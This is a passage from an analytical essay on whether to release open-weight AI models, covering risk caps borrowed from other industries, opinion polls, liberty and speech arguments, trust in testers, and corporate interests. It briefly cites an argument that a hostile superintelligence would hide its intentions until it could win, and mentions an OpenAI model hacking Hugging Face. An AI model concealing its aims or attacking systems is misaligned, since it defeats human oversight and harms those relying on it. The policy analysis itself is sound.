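| Expected value, deciding today | Release (+25) | Release (+340) |
| Tenfold weight on catastrophe | Withhold (−65) | Release (+250) |
| Cap of one in 10,000 | Withhold | Withhold |
| Wait for evidence if the step is irreversible | Wait (+30, against +25 now) | Release now (+340, against +310 for waiting) |

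Even a 2% risk would be worth taking for the larger benefits, so the study could not change the decision. Only the cap leads to the same decision regardless of how good the model is.

### Caps for reactors, aircraft and AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews caps on risk in other industries. The collection *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk* covers limits on nuclear risk in several countries.

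The nearest historical precedent for AI is the Manhattan Project, where scientists considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept a three-in-a-million chance. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, this is the only documented attempt to set a limit for that risk.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has proposed a limit on the risk of human extinction from AI. In testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, he set the limit at about one in 100 million a year and compared it with the background risk from asteroids, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

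| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| Aircraft failure that prevents safe flight and landing (US) | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Damage to a reactor's core (US) | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Large release of radioactivity from a reactor (US) | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Death of a member of the public from a nuclear plant (UK) | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
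| Atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere (Compton) | 3 in a million |
| Human extinction caused by AI (Russell's proposal) | About 1 in 100 million per year |

Russell derives the proposal from nuclear power. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if one meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the limit for extinction should be 10 to 100 times stricter. But his figure for a meltdown is 1,000 times stricter than the American limit on core damage. Applied to the American limit, the same reasoning gives an extinction limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year.

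The looser cap would still rule out AI development if some insiders are right about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That is about 1% a year, at least 1,000 times the looser cap and a million times Russell's.

These figures are for AI as a whole, and releasing one open model adds only part of that risk. Suppose Ben is right that a release adds a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, spread over one year, and that the catastrophe is an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, as in Righetti's central estimate. The average person's added chance of death would be about one in six million, well within what British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable for an individual. But the risk would exceed a British limit on accidents that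 kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues report that British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat anything above a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. Ben's estimate is five times that chance, for an event that would kill 2,500 times as many people.

Some regulators lower the allowed probability of an accident faster than the death toll rises. The Dutch nuclear rule allows a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, but only one in ten million for 100 people. Extended to 2.5 million deaths, it would allow a yearly chance of about one in six quadrillion, which no test could verify. The rule was designed for accidents at power stations and gives no useful guidance at this scale.

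Risk caps borrowed from other industries also carry over regulators' judgements about benefits. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, and finds that government agencies commonly set the acceptable risk by weighing it against the technology's benefits. A cap for reactors therefore reflects the value of electricity. Applying the same cap to open models assumes that they are about as valuable, which is one of the points in dispute.

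A risk cap, like a break-even probability written down in advance, stops people from seeing an estimate first and then deciding that it is acceptable. But it also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Because nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, Koessler and colleagues recommend using caps to inform decisions but not to determine them.

The scope of the cap also matters. American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of about 30 in a million for each of three hazards, but regulators later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A cap on each AI release would still let risk build up over many releases. A yearly cap on all releases would prevent this, but somebody would have to divide the allowance among competing companies in several countries.

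### What the public says it would accept

The most direct questions about this trade-off come from a survey of 933 Australians in Noetel's *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). Of those surveyed, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. To cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority would accept even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

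Expected value alone can't easily explain that refusal. Someone with 40 years left to live would lose 0.4 years on average from a 1% chance of catastrophe, even if the catastrophe killed everyone, against a gain of 20 years. To refuse, they would have to give catastrophe more than 50 times its ordinary weight, which is far more than Dev does. But they might also be thinking of their grandchildren, or not believe that anyone could deliver the benefits. Some people probably just reject bargains of this kind.

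Americans are more divided when safety would put their country at a disadvantage. In a September 2026 poll by Public First for Politico, 43% would accept the US falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to lead. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) reports that 48% favoured pausing development of more advanced systems and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

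Many people who see the danger don't give it much political priority. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A politician would expect strong demand for caps based on the first number but hardly any based on the second.

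These questions are about AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence on open weights. Someone who would delay superintelligence for a decade might still want to download today's models. The most relevant finding may be from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In that poll, 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but respondents worried much more about other people using AI to do harm, which open release makes harder to prevent.

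### Zero tolerance, and the same argument turned round

Russell told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level of risk for human extinction would presumably be zero. The interviewer objected that countries build weapons that might destroy whole nations. Russell agreed that nobody demands zero risk from weapons, but said governments work hard to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands, while people are making AI available as quickly and widely as possible.

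The reply is a good reason to control access to dangerous models, but it doesn't justify a limit of zero. Almost anything could add some tiny chance of catastrophe, including a closed model, a virology course or a cheaper machine for making DNA. Withholding a model could also add risk, if a researcher would have used it to find a vaccine. Taken literally, zero tolerance would forbid both releasing and withholding a model. Russell's own figure of one in 100 million avoids this problem because it is strict but above zero.

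An openness advocate can likewise refuse to accept any added chance of permanent tyranny. Ana thinks that withholding the model makes the chance of a serious abuse of power 0.05% higher than releasing it would. If she accepts no added risk of either disaster, she can neither release the model nor withhold it. Any cap below 0.05% that applied to both dangers would also rule out both options, for Ben as well as for Ana.

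*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about catastrophes by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Even with practical safety measures, they put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10% for weapons and cyberattacks, and also for the centralisation of power. These catastrophes could fall far short of extinction or permanent tyranny, but anyone who wants a strict cap on one of these dangers still needs a reason not to cap the other.

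One possible reason to reject any added risk of catastrophe from open models is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On this view, a company that publishes a model is responsible for what attackers do with it, but a company that keeps its model closed isn't responsible if that helps a future dictator take power. Many people find this distinction convincing. However, it supports a developer's decision to withhold its own model better than it supports a ban, because a government that bans open models is also acting, and would share responsibility if the ban helped someone seize power.

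Dev's extra weight on catastrophe has a similar problem. Buchak's rule gives more weight to the worst outcomes, whatever causes them, and Dev considers a serious abuse of power exactly as bad as a catastrophe. If he multiplies both by ten, his balance with his own probabilities is 60 − 1,200 = −1,140, so he still opposes release. With Ben's probabilities, the balance is 210 − 50 = +160, so he would support it. When he multiplied only catastrophe by ten, the balance with Ben's probabilities was −20, and he would still have opposed release. Weighting both outcomes equally therefore makes the disagreement one about probabilities rather than values.

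He could avoid this by deciding that a catastrophe is worse than tyranny, but some people would rank them the other way. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* responds to an argument that strongly risk-averse people should hasten human extinction, because the worst futures might be ones in which people survive in misery. The paper rejects this conclusion, partly because people could work on preventing those futures instead. But the argument shows that caution doesn't always favour the same policy. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than an epidemic that kills millions may favour open release out of caution.

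### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander, the neutral blogger from the first section, asks when safety advocates should act, as well as how much risk they should accept. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, he argues that the public resents even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but demands drastic action once something has gone wrong, citing 9/11, Covid and the hacking of Hugging Face. Because campaigning beforehand uses up so much influence, he would do it only where acting after the first disaster would be too late.

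He thinks AI takeover meets this condition. A hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor, but unlike Japan, it would wait until it could win. Learning to control such a system could also take years, so researchers can't wait for a warning before they start.

Hacking does not meet the condition. Unless defenders prove able to cope, Alexander expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open models and the government to then ban the models. He doesn't find it plausible that governments would do nothing while the internet collapsed.

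He finds bioterrorism scarier but reaches mostly the same conclusion. In Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by people outside governments, the median number of deaths is zero. The classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread well enough to kill on a vast scale. He argues that before AI makes attackers 1,000 times more effective, it will make them twice as effective. An anthrax campaign might then kill two people instead of one, and the government would panic and ban everything.

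Alexander raises the strongest objection himself. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between when AI makes them twice as deadly and when it makes them a thousand times as deadly. He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm people.

We can put rough numbers on the objection. If attackers make an average of λ attempts a year at random times, the chance of no attempt in T years is e^(−λT). Righetti's central estimates for a highly capable AI add up to about one attempt every five years to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. If the dangerous interval lasted two years, the chance of no such attempt during it would be about two in three. For a 90% chance of at least one warning, attackers would have to try more than once a year. Alexander also counts cruder attacks,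 which are more common. But investigators would have to discover that AI had helped, which could be hard if the attacker ran an open model offline.

Alexander's essay doesn't resolve a further problem. A ban could not recall models that were already published, so waiting for a first attack before imposing one is safe only if every model published before then is too weak to enable a much worse attack.

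It is also unclear how large a disaster would make governments act. Alexander thinks two deaths might be enough. Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that an AI company's chief executive told Russell it would take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considered this the best case, because the alternative was a larger and perhaps irreversible disaster. But in June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 though no disaster had happened. This supports Alexander's confidence that governments will act, but weakens his claim that they won't act before a disaster.

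All of these are predictions, and so is his view that a campaign against open weights would fail. His judgements about acceptable loss are separate. He accepts billion-dollar hacks and a few anthrax deaths as consequences of waiting, and admits that this sounds callous. He also thinks the possible benefits of open weights are so great that their supporters deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

Someone could agree with every prediction and still object to letting two people die so that a government will pay attention. Better forecasts of how governments react would not change that person's mind. Alexander, though, would probably want earlier action on bioterrorism if he became convinced that no small attack would come first, because his own rule would then require it. His position on hacking depends less on a prediction like this and more on his judgement that people can bear the losses.

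### Risks that people did not choose

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Russell has likewise said that governments are letting private companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Both object to who makes the decision as well as to the odds.

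AI Impacts notes that Compton's three-in-a-million risk is about the same as the risk of a single skydive. Across the 1945 world population, it came to about 7,000 expected deaths. But a skydiver chooses to jump, while hardly anyone alive in 1945 knew that scientists were considering the question.

Expected value leaves out this difference because it adds up everybody's gains and losses, so enough profit for software companies could outweigh a danger to a farmer who never uses AI. If a catastrophe killed 2.5 million people, Ben's estimate implies that the release would give that farmer about the same chance of dying as five commercial flights. That risk is small, but unlike an airline passenger, the farmer did not choose it and may get nothing in return.

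Koessler and colleagues list consent as one of the conditions that can make a risk acceptable. Getting everyone's consent would be impossible, because some of the world's eight billion people would veto releasing the model and others would veto keeping it closed. A more practical requirement is that everyone exposed can expect a benefit that outweighs their own risk. Open models might meet this requirement more easily than closed ones in places where people can't afford a subscription, but only if those people have computers that can run them.

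Alternatively, a legitimate authority could consent for everyone. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have a better claim than companies to set the acceptable risk, because the public would suffer much of the harm. But the US Congress has no authority to accept the risk of an epidemic on behalf of people in Kenya, who couldn't vote its members out afterwards. Consent to publishing weights also can't be withdrawn, whereas voters who change their minds about a closed service can have their government restrict it.

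The people affected include future generations, who can't be asked. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* points out a difficulty with the argument that we should be especially cautious on their behalf because some of them would hate the gamble. Our choices affect which people will exist and how they will feel about risk, so there is no fixed group whose attitudes we could respect.

None of this automatically favours closed models. Coxon and Russell were criticising frontier companies, which mostly keep their models closed, and nobody asked the public whether those companies should decide who may use powerful AI. But believing that people are entitled to a say in the decision is different from thinking p is high or giving catastrophe a heavy weight. Ana could accept Ben's 0.05%, agree that the expected benefits are larger than the expected harm, and still think that the company had no right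 to take the risk on the farmer's behalf.

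## Liberty, openness and distrust of gatekeepers

Many openness advocates think that no company or government is entitled to choose which tools other people may own, even if it chooses carefully. In the inequality, this conviction is part of L, the value of openness apart from its effects. Ben gave L 5 points and Carla gave it 150. Real advocates rarely reveal their figure for L, because they usually defend openness both as a right and as good policy.

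To help separate these, suppose that releasing the model adds a 1.2% chance of catastrophe, as Ana believes, and that gatekeepers will never abuse their power, so q is zero. Ben then has 15 points in favour of release and 120 against, so he opposes it. Carla has 160 in favour and still supports it. Both suppositions are necessary, because someone who grants the danger and still wants open weights may just fear tyranny more than epidemics.

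I know of no advocate who has answered exactly this question, but several have come close.

### The freedom to run a program

The free software movement, which the programmer Richard Stallman started in the 1980s, has the most explicit principles. Its GNU Project lists four freedoms every user should have: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to share exact copies, and to share modified ones. Open weights provide these freedoms only in part, and a licence that forbids military use, like Meta's, violates the first.

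Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, considers a licence that forbids using a program for torture. He thinks it would fail, because the state enforces licences and a state that tortures people would ignore this one. He also expects restrictions to multiply, since people disagree about which uses are wrong, until nobody could rely on free software for anything. But he adds that such a restriction "is worse than ineffective; it is wrong too". He argues that the maker of a pen shouldn't control what people write with it, even though someone may use it to write an order to torture a dissident.

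Stallman therefore concedes a serious harm but keeps his view for a reason about power, not consequences. But a pen is an easy case, because the torturer could give the order without it. Stallman never considers a restriction that would prevent a program from helping to kill millions of people. His L is clearly above zero, but the essay doesn't show how large it is.

His view is also compatible with some safety measures. He supports laws against harmful acts such as fraud, and he says developers need not write features that lend themselves to uses they disapprove of. Removing dangerous biology from a model's training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, would be a choice of this kind.

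Other essays from the movement mix principles with predictions. One GNU Project page calls a program that its users don't control "an instrument of unjust power", a claim that doesn't depend on how kindly the developer behaves. The GNU Project's *Why Software Should Be Free* compares proprietary software to toll roads, which cost more to build and run than free ones. That argument rests on effects, so it would fail if proprietary software produced good enough results. The GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* predicts that developers will generally follow their own interests, then says that users deserve control over their programs. Evidence could refute the prediction without affecting the claim about what users deserve.

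### Code as speech

In the early 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm. The State Department refused permission for both the code and the academic paper describing it, so he sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that his source code expressed scientific ideas and that the First Amendment therefore protected it.

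People often cite this case for the slogan "code is speech", but the court withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The opinion has no legal force, though other courts have followed its reasoning. One of them accepted in 2001 that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld a ban on distributing it. So even if weights are speech, the government may sometimes restrict them.

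The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, represented Bernstein. It made the same argument when the government restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026. EFF said that free expression requires access to tools like these, but that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations". This comes close to answering the question directly, because EFF gives openness a lot of weight but accepts that a large enough danger would outweigh it. Much of its complaint was that the government had singled out one company without clear standards, over abilities that EFF didn't think were unusual.

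TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) is firmer. It accepts that what chatbots told people has led to tragedies, and wants companies to work hard to prevent more, but holds that "we protect speech precisely because it is powerful". However, it defends what chatbots say, not the publication of weights, and none of the speech it cites as precedent, such as flag burning and lies about military honours, could start an epidemic.

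The encryption activist Timothy May makes the boldest concession in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*. He predicted that untraceable communication would let people trade national secrets and create markets for assassination. He wrote that many of the government's fears about security and crime "will be valid", then urged readers to rise up and bring this world about. He may be a real Carla, but he also thought nobody could stop the technology, and it is easier to accept a harm you don't think anyone can prevent.

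Others reached a similar policy by weighing effects. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council committee advising the American government recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, because the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages "on balance". The committee also wanted to keep some export controls, partly to give the security agencies time to adjust. If it had found the dangers greater, its reasoning would have required different advice.

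It is doubtful that the law will treat weights as speech. Rozenshtein supports open models but thinks they have no general First Amendment protection. Programmers read one another's source code, but weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't understand by looking at them, and their main use is to make a machine do something. Judge Krause (2026) applied similar reasoning to files for printing guns in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Writing for a federal appeals court in February, she said that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code, and that whether it covers other code depends on who is communicating what to whom. Defense Distributed (2026), which published the files, asked the Supreme Court in August to review the ruling. Under Krause's approach, a scientist who shares weights so that colleagues can study them would probably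 have a better claim to protection than a company launching a product.

### The Age of Dislightenment

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, replies to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most advanced models. He says that if AI progress stalls, licensing will be unnecessary but tolerable. His argument focuses on the case that worries safety advocates most, in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. He thinks licensing would be most dangerous then.

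He argues that nobody can guarantee that people won't misuse a general-purpose model, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. Regulators who insist on a guarantee will have to keep the public on a restricted service and leave the full model to a few companies. The people inside those companies will then be far more powerful than everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them. Anyone who wants power will try to steal the weights, train a rival model or get a senior job at one of the companies or the regulator, so criminals and governments will eventually have the full model while ordinary people won't.

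Howard concedes here that AI may be enormously powerful, but not that releasing it would make catastrophe more likely. He expects most people to use open models to create and to protect, so he never has to say what he would do if release were very dangerous. His assumption that AI may be so powerful also supports his conclusion less than it seems to. If AI becomes ten times as powerful, a catastrophe and an abuse of power might both be ten times as bad. Multiplying both A and D by ten changes Ben's balance from +30 to +165 and Ana's from −105 to −1,140, so each becomes surer of the verdict they already had. Howard also needs to claim that release prevents more abuse than it causes catastrophe, which is a claim about probabilities. In an earlier article, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) based such a claim on history, which they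 think shows that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

Howard also appeals to values. He objects to "an undemocratic licensing board" deciding who may build the most powerful technology on the planet, an objection that would hold even if the board decided well. He compares open AI to the Enlightenment's gamble on giving everyone education and the vote. The conservative philosopher Joseph de Maistre thought people too wicked to be free, and Howard replies that the Enlightenment's results proved him wrong. But this makes trust in ordinary people partly an empirical matter, and the evidence from schools and elections may not carry over to AI, because a society can thrive when nearly everyone uses a new freedom well, but not if the few who misuse it can each kill a great many people.

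Safety advocates say that nobody can take back published weights, and Howard similarly warns that the effects of regulation may be impossible to undo. A legislature can repeal a law, but he fears that by then the licensed companies would be too strong to challenge, which is another forecast. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. AI has since advanced much faster than that estimate would suggest, which weakens his case for waiting but not his worry about concentrated power.

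### Owning your tools

A tenant with a kind landlord may pay a fair rent for life, but still lives there by permission. Political philosophers call this kind of dependence domination, and some think it is bad even if the landlord never takes advantage of it. An openness advocate who objects to depending on a closed AI developer in this way won't be reassured by the developer's good behaviour.

Most advocates who talk about ownership are mainly worried that a provider will treat its customers badly. Krikorian, who made the comparison with farmers' tractors, thinks the important question is whether a customer could leave. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, Zuckerberg complains of arbitrary restrictions on mobile platforms and warns that the owner of a closed model can change the service that developers rely on. Strong contracts and portable data could address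 much of this concern without anyone publishing model weights.

Alexander wants open weights mainly because they would help people stay independent. In the Astral Codex Ten essay he says there are other ways for people to enter the age of advanced AI with their independence, though they are "fewer and harder". If somebody found a reliable one, he would lose his main reason for wanting open weights.

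Zuckerberg values openness for its effects. In 2024 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if a model's abilities changed fundamentally and releasing it seemed irresponsible, "then we won't". Asked how open models would stop a biological attack, he argued that strong AI protects computer systems from weaker AI, but admitted that he didn't know whether everything works like that. He still worried more about one untrustworthy company or government having a much stronger AI than everyone else.

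He said much the same in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. But by then Meta had released a closed model, Muse Spark, and he was promoting an assistant that people use through Meta. An argument for giving everyone access to AI doesn't establish that they should be allowed to own it.

According to Fortune (2024), the investor Marc Andreessen likewise supports open-source AI as a safeguard against control by a few big companies and government agencies. He has dismissed many of the critics' concerns as fear of disruption, so he hasn't had to say what he would give up if they were right.

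### Sovereignty

Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter apply the word "sovereignty" to both companies and the United States. For a company, it means keeping its data, its customised models and the knowledge it builds up. For a country, it can mean being able to run hospitals and ministries on AI that no foreign government can switch off. The June order against Fable 5 showed other countries why they might want this. The Next Web describes it as the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than chips.

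Concern for national sovereignty can lead people to support different policies. American open models would make France less dependent on Washington but would also reduce Washington's influence over France. An American who wants the United States to lead and a French official who wants independence could sign the same letter and later disagree about whether to publish the most capable models.

Safety arguments can also contain a view about which states should have power. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sells models to the American government while warning about China. It concludes that the fear of capability in "the wrong state's hands" may be sound American policy but isn't a safety argument. But preventing a dictatorship from using AI for repression would make many people safer, so it can be both. Still, somebody in Brazil or India could accept every measurement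 of what a model can do and not want America to decide which states may have it.

It is unclear from the letter whether its signatories value sovereignty for its own sake. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but don't say what they would do if open release made everyone less safe overall. They ask for protections tied to demonstrated harms, which suggests that some of them would accept restrictions once the harm was clear. The roughly 270 signatories probably don't all agree on this.

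### What safety advocates want to protect

Safety advocates tend to start with people who never chose to use the technology. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023), written for a university course on deep learning, defines the goal of safety as protecting individuals and society from harm, and gives the example of pedestrians hit by self-driving cars. A person who catches an engineered virus, like the pedestrian, never chose to use the technology involved.

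Openness advocates also care about bystanders. Stallman wants the law to punish fraud, and Howard wants to hold people liable for what they do with AI, just as we punish a blackmailer and not the company that made the computer. Punishment and liability work well when police can find the offender, the threat of prison deters people and courts can compensate the victims. Someone who uses an offline model to start an epidemic might escape detection or not care about prison, and no court could compensate millions of dead people. Howard also suggests securing dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA, which would help more. Here the two sides mainly disagree about whether such measures are enough, and evidence could show whether they are.

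Another commitment is to people who haven't been born yet. Nielsen (2024) considers the fast growth of technological power the central problem of the century and asks how to supply enough safety for civilisation to flourish. Future people make little difference to how we should compare an epidemic that kills 2.5 million with other disasters of that size, because humanity would recover, but they matter enormously if the danger is extinction. This may be one reason so many safety advocates stay neutral about open weights, since they expect that danger to come first from the frontier companies. Howard also has future generations in mind when he warns of a return to feudalism that nobody could reverse.

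Safety advocates also care about liberty. Amodei wrote for Anthropic that one of his fears about authoritarian governments is that they will use AI for "incredibly deep repression of their own people". Yo Shavit has designed ways for governments to inspect computer chips to verify what AI models people are training. Howard quotes him saying that policing citizens' personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard thinks effective control would require such policing, so on this point he and Shavit share a value but disagree about a fact.

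It would therefore be unfair to assume that every safety advocate's L is zero, like Ana's. If Ana gave openness 50 points, ten times as many as Ben, she would still vote against him, with 65 points in favour of release and 120 against.

Some safety advocates have changed their views on openness after learning new facts. Alexander objected to OpenAI's original plan to share its work because he assumed in 2016 that advanced AI would be an algorithm anyone could run and improve. He worried less once it became clear that building advanced AI takes huge amounts of computing power, since people who download a model can use it but mostly can't improve it.

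### What people mean by distrust

Someone who says "I don't trust the AI companies" may be predicting that the companies will raise prices, spy on users or help someone seize power. That prediction is part of q, and new evidence about how the companies behave should change it.

Distrust of gatekeepers can also be a moral judgement that nobody should have so much power without answering to the people it affects. Howard quotes Marietje Schaake, a technology policy expert at Stanford, who imagines the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that banks should write their own rules on money laundering because finance is too complicated for lawmakers. Congress would laugh at him, and would be right to even if he were honest. A good record doesn't answer this objection, though an elected overseer or a right of appeal might.

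Distrust can also be a refusal to accept estimates of danger from someone who benefits from them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers stand to gain when governments scrutinise open ones. Krikorian says the loudest safety arguments came around the time models became cheap, and attributes this to incentives, not a conspiracy. This distrust matters mainly because it determines whether a study will change anyone's mind, and so whether evidence can end the dispute.

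Suppose Ben's estimate of 0.05% comes from a one-in-24 chance that the release adds 1.2% to the risk, and that otherwise it adds nothing. Someone then reports that the model is dangerous. The table compares two possible sources of that report. If the model is dangerous, Ben expects either source to report it 90% of the time, but he thinks the rival company would often report danger that isn't there.

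| Who wrote the report | Chance of reporting danger if there is none | Ben's new p | Ben's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent tester | 5% | 0.53% | Withhold |
| A rival company | 60% | 0.07% | Release |

Ben's break-even probability is 0.35%, so the same words reverse his decision in one case and hardly affect him in the other. This is reasonable, because if he thought the company would report danger every time, he would learn nothing from its report.

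Someone who ignores a company's report that a model is dangerous should keep the view he held before reading it. The company's interest in calling the model dangerous doesn't show that the model is safe. Reports that go against the reporter's interest deserve more belief. When Reflection AI reported its own model's high score on dangerous pathogens, for example, safety advocates had little reason to doubt it.

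Distrust is harder to overcome when only the interested party has the evidence. In August 2026, Congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic for its logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In a second letter that September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released them and had not fully answered most of his questions. The logs might have supported Anthropic's account, but nobody outside the company could check.

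### Who may decide

In the encryption dispute, officials also often hinted that the public would agree with them if it could see the classified evidence. Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council's committee had security clearances and could see it. They concluded that people could debate the policy reasonably without the secrets, which mattered in particular cases but not for the general picture. Someone promptly posted this finding to a mailing list of encryption activists under the heading *If you knew what we knew* (1996).

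This suggests that people who deeply distrust the government will listen to a panel independent of it. But the activists welcomed this finding, and we don't know whether they would have believed the same 13 people if the finding had been that the secrets justified a ban.

A similar panel could examine companies' unpublished tests of biological risk. Its job would be harder because it couldn't publish the exact questions and answers, which might help an attacker. It could still publish its methods and overall results, as the organisers of the Active Site trial did. Anyone can repeat the tests on an open model after its release, but by then it is too late to withhold the weights. The developer could therefore give several testers early access, including one chosen by openness advocates, and let each report separately.

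Independent testing can address doubts about the numbers, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable or give the testers a right to forbid anything. Amodei wants testing to be mandatory, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring developers to pass such tests before selling or distributing a model in the American market. A testing body that only publishes results informs people about what they are choosing, but if it can block a release, it becomes a gatekeeper, and Howard's objection to licensing boards applies to it.

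That objection would be weaker if a legislature fixed the threshold before anyone saw the results, applied it to open and closed models alike, and let developers appeal to a court. The National Research Council recommended that encryption policy be based on open public discussion and the rule of law, and EFF asks for AI rules that are "rational and evenhanded". The June order against Fable 5 met few of these conditions, so people who condemned it could accept a better process without contradicting themselves. But that process would have authority in only one country. Amodei thinks testing must be global to work, which would require China's agreement, and voters would have less control over a board that answered to both Washington and Beijing.

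Stallman and May might reject even an accurate, fair and elected board, because they object to anyone having that power over other people's tools. Howard, EFF and Zuckerberg have each made statements suggesting they could accept some limits. One way to find out where an openness advocate stands is to ask them, before any testing, to name a tester whose bad result would persuade them to oppose a release. Evidence might resolve the disagreement with anyone who can name one. Those who can't may think that every available tester is biased, in which case a better tester would help, or may believe that no result could give anyone the right to decide.

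## Whether commercial interest explains the positions

Many people in this dispute think their opponents hold their views because those views are profitable. If they are right, Ana's beliefs and Carla's values hardly matter, at least when the two speak for companies, because they would adopt whatever estimates and principles suited their employers. We can check this claim against how companies behave. It implies that companies in the same business will take the same side, and that they will switch sides when their business changes.

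### Who gains from open models

Artzi, a Cornell professor, thinks everyone involved has kept the debate shallow because its complications don't serve their goals. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and open ones threaten their valuations. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when many developers train and run models, especially if none of them is big enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face earns its money as a platform for sharing models. After an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, it asked OpenAI for $100 million, which looked to Artzi like a request for a gift to the platform, perhaps to attract users. Artzi says that academics, including himself, need open models for their research. He also discloses that he works for Google DeepMind, but his account of these interests omits Google.

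Several reporters reached similar conclusions. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), how a company makes money "can help predict its position". Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on Nvidia's chips, so open models could eventually become Nvidia's main source of customers. Companies like Replit that build products on other companies' models want those models to be cheaper. Closed developers have the most to lose, and in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of the company Mill described the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models as "existential".

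Artzi also asks who will pay for open models. Volunteers can write software with little more than their time, but somebody has to buy the hardware and electricity to train a large model. A chip maker might pay. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that Nvidia can offer powerful open models at low cost because its main aim is to sell more chips. The Chinese state might also pay, and Artzi thinks it probably does, although the finances of Chinese laboratories are hard to see from outside.

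Commercial interest may explain who builds open models better than it explains who defends them. If Nvidia or the Chinese government stopped benefiting from open models, the supply of them could shrink even if openness advocates had won the debate.

### Three closed developers and one letter

When the industry's letter on open weights came out on 24 July 2026, commercial interest seemed to explain the list of signatories almost perfectly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* said that the three big companies missing from the list, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown.

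Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, though Artzi's post still listed OpenAI among the opponents of open models on 28 July. By then, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, only Anthropic was defending the business model that all three companies depend on.

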